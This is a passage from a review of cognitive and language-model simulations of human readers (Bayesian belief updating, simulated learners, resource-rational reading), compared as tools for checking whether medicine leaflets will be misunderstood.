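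The evidence that the Bayesian target behaves like real people is thinner. A language model acting as judge scored its conversations 81.3 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people and about 64 for the plain language models. Since the judge rated a simulation slightly above actual people, its scores can only be a coarse measure of human-likeness. Moore and colleagues also compared simulated beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian target and 0.145 for both language models, compared with 0.151 when another real person's belief was used as the prediction. They call this a pilot because it covers one claim and 76 participants. It suggests that people who start from similar beliefs end up about 15 points apart, which is another reason to predict the share of readers who go wrong, not which ones.

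### When the language model does the arithmetic

Moore and colleagues' rule runs as ordinary code. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, instead give a language model an equation for how someone updates beliefs and have it behave accordingly. One such equation, from the economist David Grether, changes Bayes' rule by adding two exponents:

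new belief ∝ (strength of evidence)^*β* × (prior belief)^*α*

With both exponents at 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose a patient is 80 per cent sure that the two medicines are safe together, and the warning is 9 to 1 evidence that they are not. A Bayesian patient would then be 31 per cent sure they are safe. A patient who underreacts to evidence, with *β* at 0.5, would still be 57 per cent sure and may well take both. An auditor can argue about whether 0.5 is right for patients who have taken both medicines for years.

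The test used *The Proceedings of the Old Bailey*, records of London criminal trials from 1674 to 1913. Each language model played the court and received the evidence in pieces. Large models shifted their verdicts in the direction each equation predicts, but small ones did so unreliably. Even when the models were instructed to follow Bayes' rule, their verdicts depended on the order of the evidence, although a Bayesian's would not.

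Cheng and colleagues then trained three small models to match the equations. On unfamiliar parameter settings, the average distance from the correct belief fell from 0.24–0.28 to 0.17–0.23. Some of that error comes from judging how strong the evidence is, which the equation leaves open. But a model that differs from its own equation by an average of 17 percentage points or more can't be used to certify a limit of one patient in a thousand, and reading the equation won't reveal the error.

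They also estimated Grether's exponents for the judges in 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases. With these numbers in their prompts, the stronger models matched the real verdicts more often than models given only a persona description, by roughly 4.7 to 9.1 per cent. The researchers had fitted the numbers to the judges' verdicts, so part of the gain may come from the prompts already containing information about those verdicts.

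Realistic simulated readers can also be used to make persuasion more effective. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade simulated decision-makers. The models trained against a mixture of decision-makers changed beliefs 2.5 to 12 per cent more than the models trained only against Bayesian ones, even when the target was GPT-5-mini. Moore and colleagues warn of the same use.

### Learners and economisers

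*Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (Woo, Rao and colleagues, 2026) models the reader almost entirely with explicit equations. Language models helped list the ideas in three open textbooks and wrote the passages and quizzes, but they don't simulate the student. For each idea, the simulated student has a strength for correct knowledge, a strength for each misconception, and memory traces of what it has read. The chance of a right answer is calculated from a weighted sum, in which knowledge has a weight of 2.2, misconceptions −1.25 and memory traces 0.38.

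If we ignore the smaller terms, the model predicts that a student with knowledge of 0.2 and a misconception of 0.6 will answer correctly 42 per cent of the time. If a passage changes these values to 0.5 and 0.3, the prediction rises to 67 per cent. Few reader models take a passage and predict answers to questions about it so directly.

Because the rules are explicit, an auditor can find their faults. The model counts a sentence as confronting a misconception if it contains words such as "incorrectly", "instead of" or "do not". "Do not take it with the blue capsules" would qualify, but so would "Do not worry about the blue capsules". Woo and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts are crude. They chose the weights while developing the simulator and haven't calibrated it against real students. In the simulation, passages adapted to each student raised quiz scores from 83.4 to 86.5 per cent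 in computer science, with no clear effect in chemistry or biology. Teachers can't yet use these figures to predict classroom results.

In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) assume that readers try to understand as much as possible with as little time and effort as possible, and use a program to work out how such a reader would behave. One part of the model chooses where to look within a word, another whether to skip or go back within a sentence, and another which sentence to reread. Each part is trained by trial and error, without human data. The model's memory is limited, so after each sentence it keeps only the few ideas that seem relevant and coherent.

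The model reproduces where people look, and also how much they remember:

| Readers or text | Share of ideas people recalled | Share the model recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Much prior knowledge | 45% | 47% |
| Little prior knowledge | 34% | 31% |
| Coherent text | 43% | 45% |
| Less coherent text | 35% | 33% |

The researchers tuned two memory thresholds to the recall data, one for readers with much prior knowledge and one for readers with little, so the match in the first two rows is partly a result of that tuning. The effect of coherence needed no such threshold and is better evidence. In a new experiment, 32 people read short passages in 30, 60 or 90 seconds, and their scores on multiple-choice questions rose from 59 to 83 per cent with more time. The model showed the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. With unlimited memory, it scored much higher than people did.

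That last result helps explain why a language model asked to play a patient may understand the leaflet too well. Bai and colleagues' simulated reader makes mistakes because it processes only part of the text and retains only part of that. An auditor can inspect these limits and the list of retained ideas. But neural networks choose the eye movements, and pretrained language models score how well words and sentences fit together. The recall test came after a 20-second distraction, so it offers little evidence about recall the next day.

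### The three kinds side by side

The table compares the approaches on the six tests for a reader model. The third column covers the four systems above that combine explicit assumptions about the reader with language models or trained networks.

| Test | Hand-built models in ACT-R or Soar | Learned simulator (Centaur) | Explicit reader with learned parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of texts | Sentences that fit the model's grammar or that the modeller encodes; any email if a network does the encoding | Any experiment that someone can put into words | Ordinary language, but on 27 claims (Moore and colleagues), three textbooks (Woo and colleagues) or one court's records (Cheng and colleagues) |
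| Outcomes predicted | Reading times, choice of noun, inferences, trust in an email | Choices in experiments, and response times | Beliefs after each message, verdicts, quiz answers, recall |
| Accuracy on new people | 62% for emails in a new experiment; hardly above a constant guess for inferences | Better than specialised models in all but one experiment; worse when it generates behaviour alone | Close to a matched person in one pilot; no human test for the simulated students |
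| Stated error | Fit to past data; no limit for a new text | Average fit per experiment; no limit for a new text | Average error of 0.14 in the pilot; no limit for a new text |
| Auditability | Rules and numbers readable, embeddings not | Parameters public but unreadable | Beliefs or memory readable, the scoring of the text not |
| Cost | Perhaps 48 to 300 hours for each kind of text | Large data collection, then little for each text | A map of beliefs or ideas for each topic, plus language-model calls |

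No approach meets the requirement of a stated error for a new text, because the error of each is known only for texts that people have already answered questions about. Centaur can process any leaflet, but the evidence for it comes only from laboratory tasks, so its advantage in the range of texts it covers is smaller than it appears.

### Dividing the work

The approaches in the table could be combined. A learned part would turn the text into claims, an explicit part would predict what the patient remembers and decides, and a nondeterministic model would cover what neither can predict. For the medicine instruction, a language model would list the possible meanings of "Do not take it with the blue capsules", including the one in which "it" is the food. ACT-R's equations would give the chance that the patient recalls the warning a day later. Where nobody knows what a patient who forgets the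 warning would do, the verifier would have to consider both that the patient admits ignorance and that the patient trusts the doctor.

Two findings support this arrangement. Moore and colleagues' explicit belief rule removed a fault that their language models had on their own. In the phishing research, models predicted decisions better from readable labels of what the sender wants than from embeddings. The learned part could also pass on several interpretations instead of only the most likely one, so that a proof would cover all of them. Centaur, or a similar model trained on data from readers, could be used to search for cases that the explicit part gets wrong, as Centaur was with the expert ratings.

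However, the explicit part can only work with what the learned part gives it. If the language model overlooks a misleading reading in 2 leaflets out of 100, the patient model never considers that reading, so the check will miss at least 2 leaflets in 100, whatever has been proved about memory or choice. If the language model that checks the text is closely related to the one that wrote it, both may also miss the same problems, such as an ambiguous "it".

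If the learned part stores only the correct meaning of the warning, the model can't predict misunderstanding, a flaw it shares with the hand-written warning chunk. Bai and colleagues partly avoid this problem by restricting what their reader sees.

These objections rule out treating the combined system as proof about patients. They matter less when it is used to find bad leaflets, because people can check the language model's interpretations directly, as they can check predicted labels for emails. A researcher can ask 100 people what a sentence tells them to do, without waiting a day, and use their answers to correct the list. Centaur can't be checked this way, because it goes from the text to the choice without producing claims that a reader could confirm or reject.
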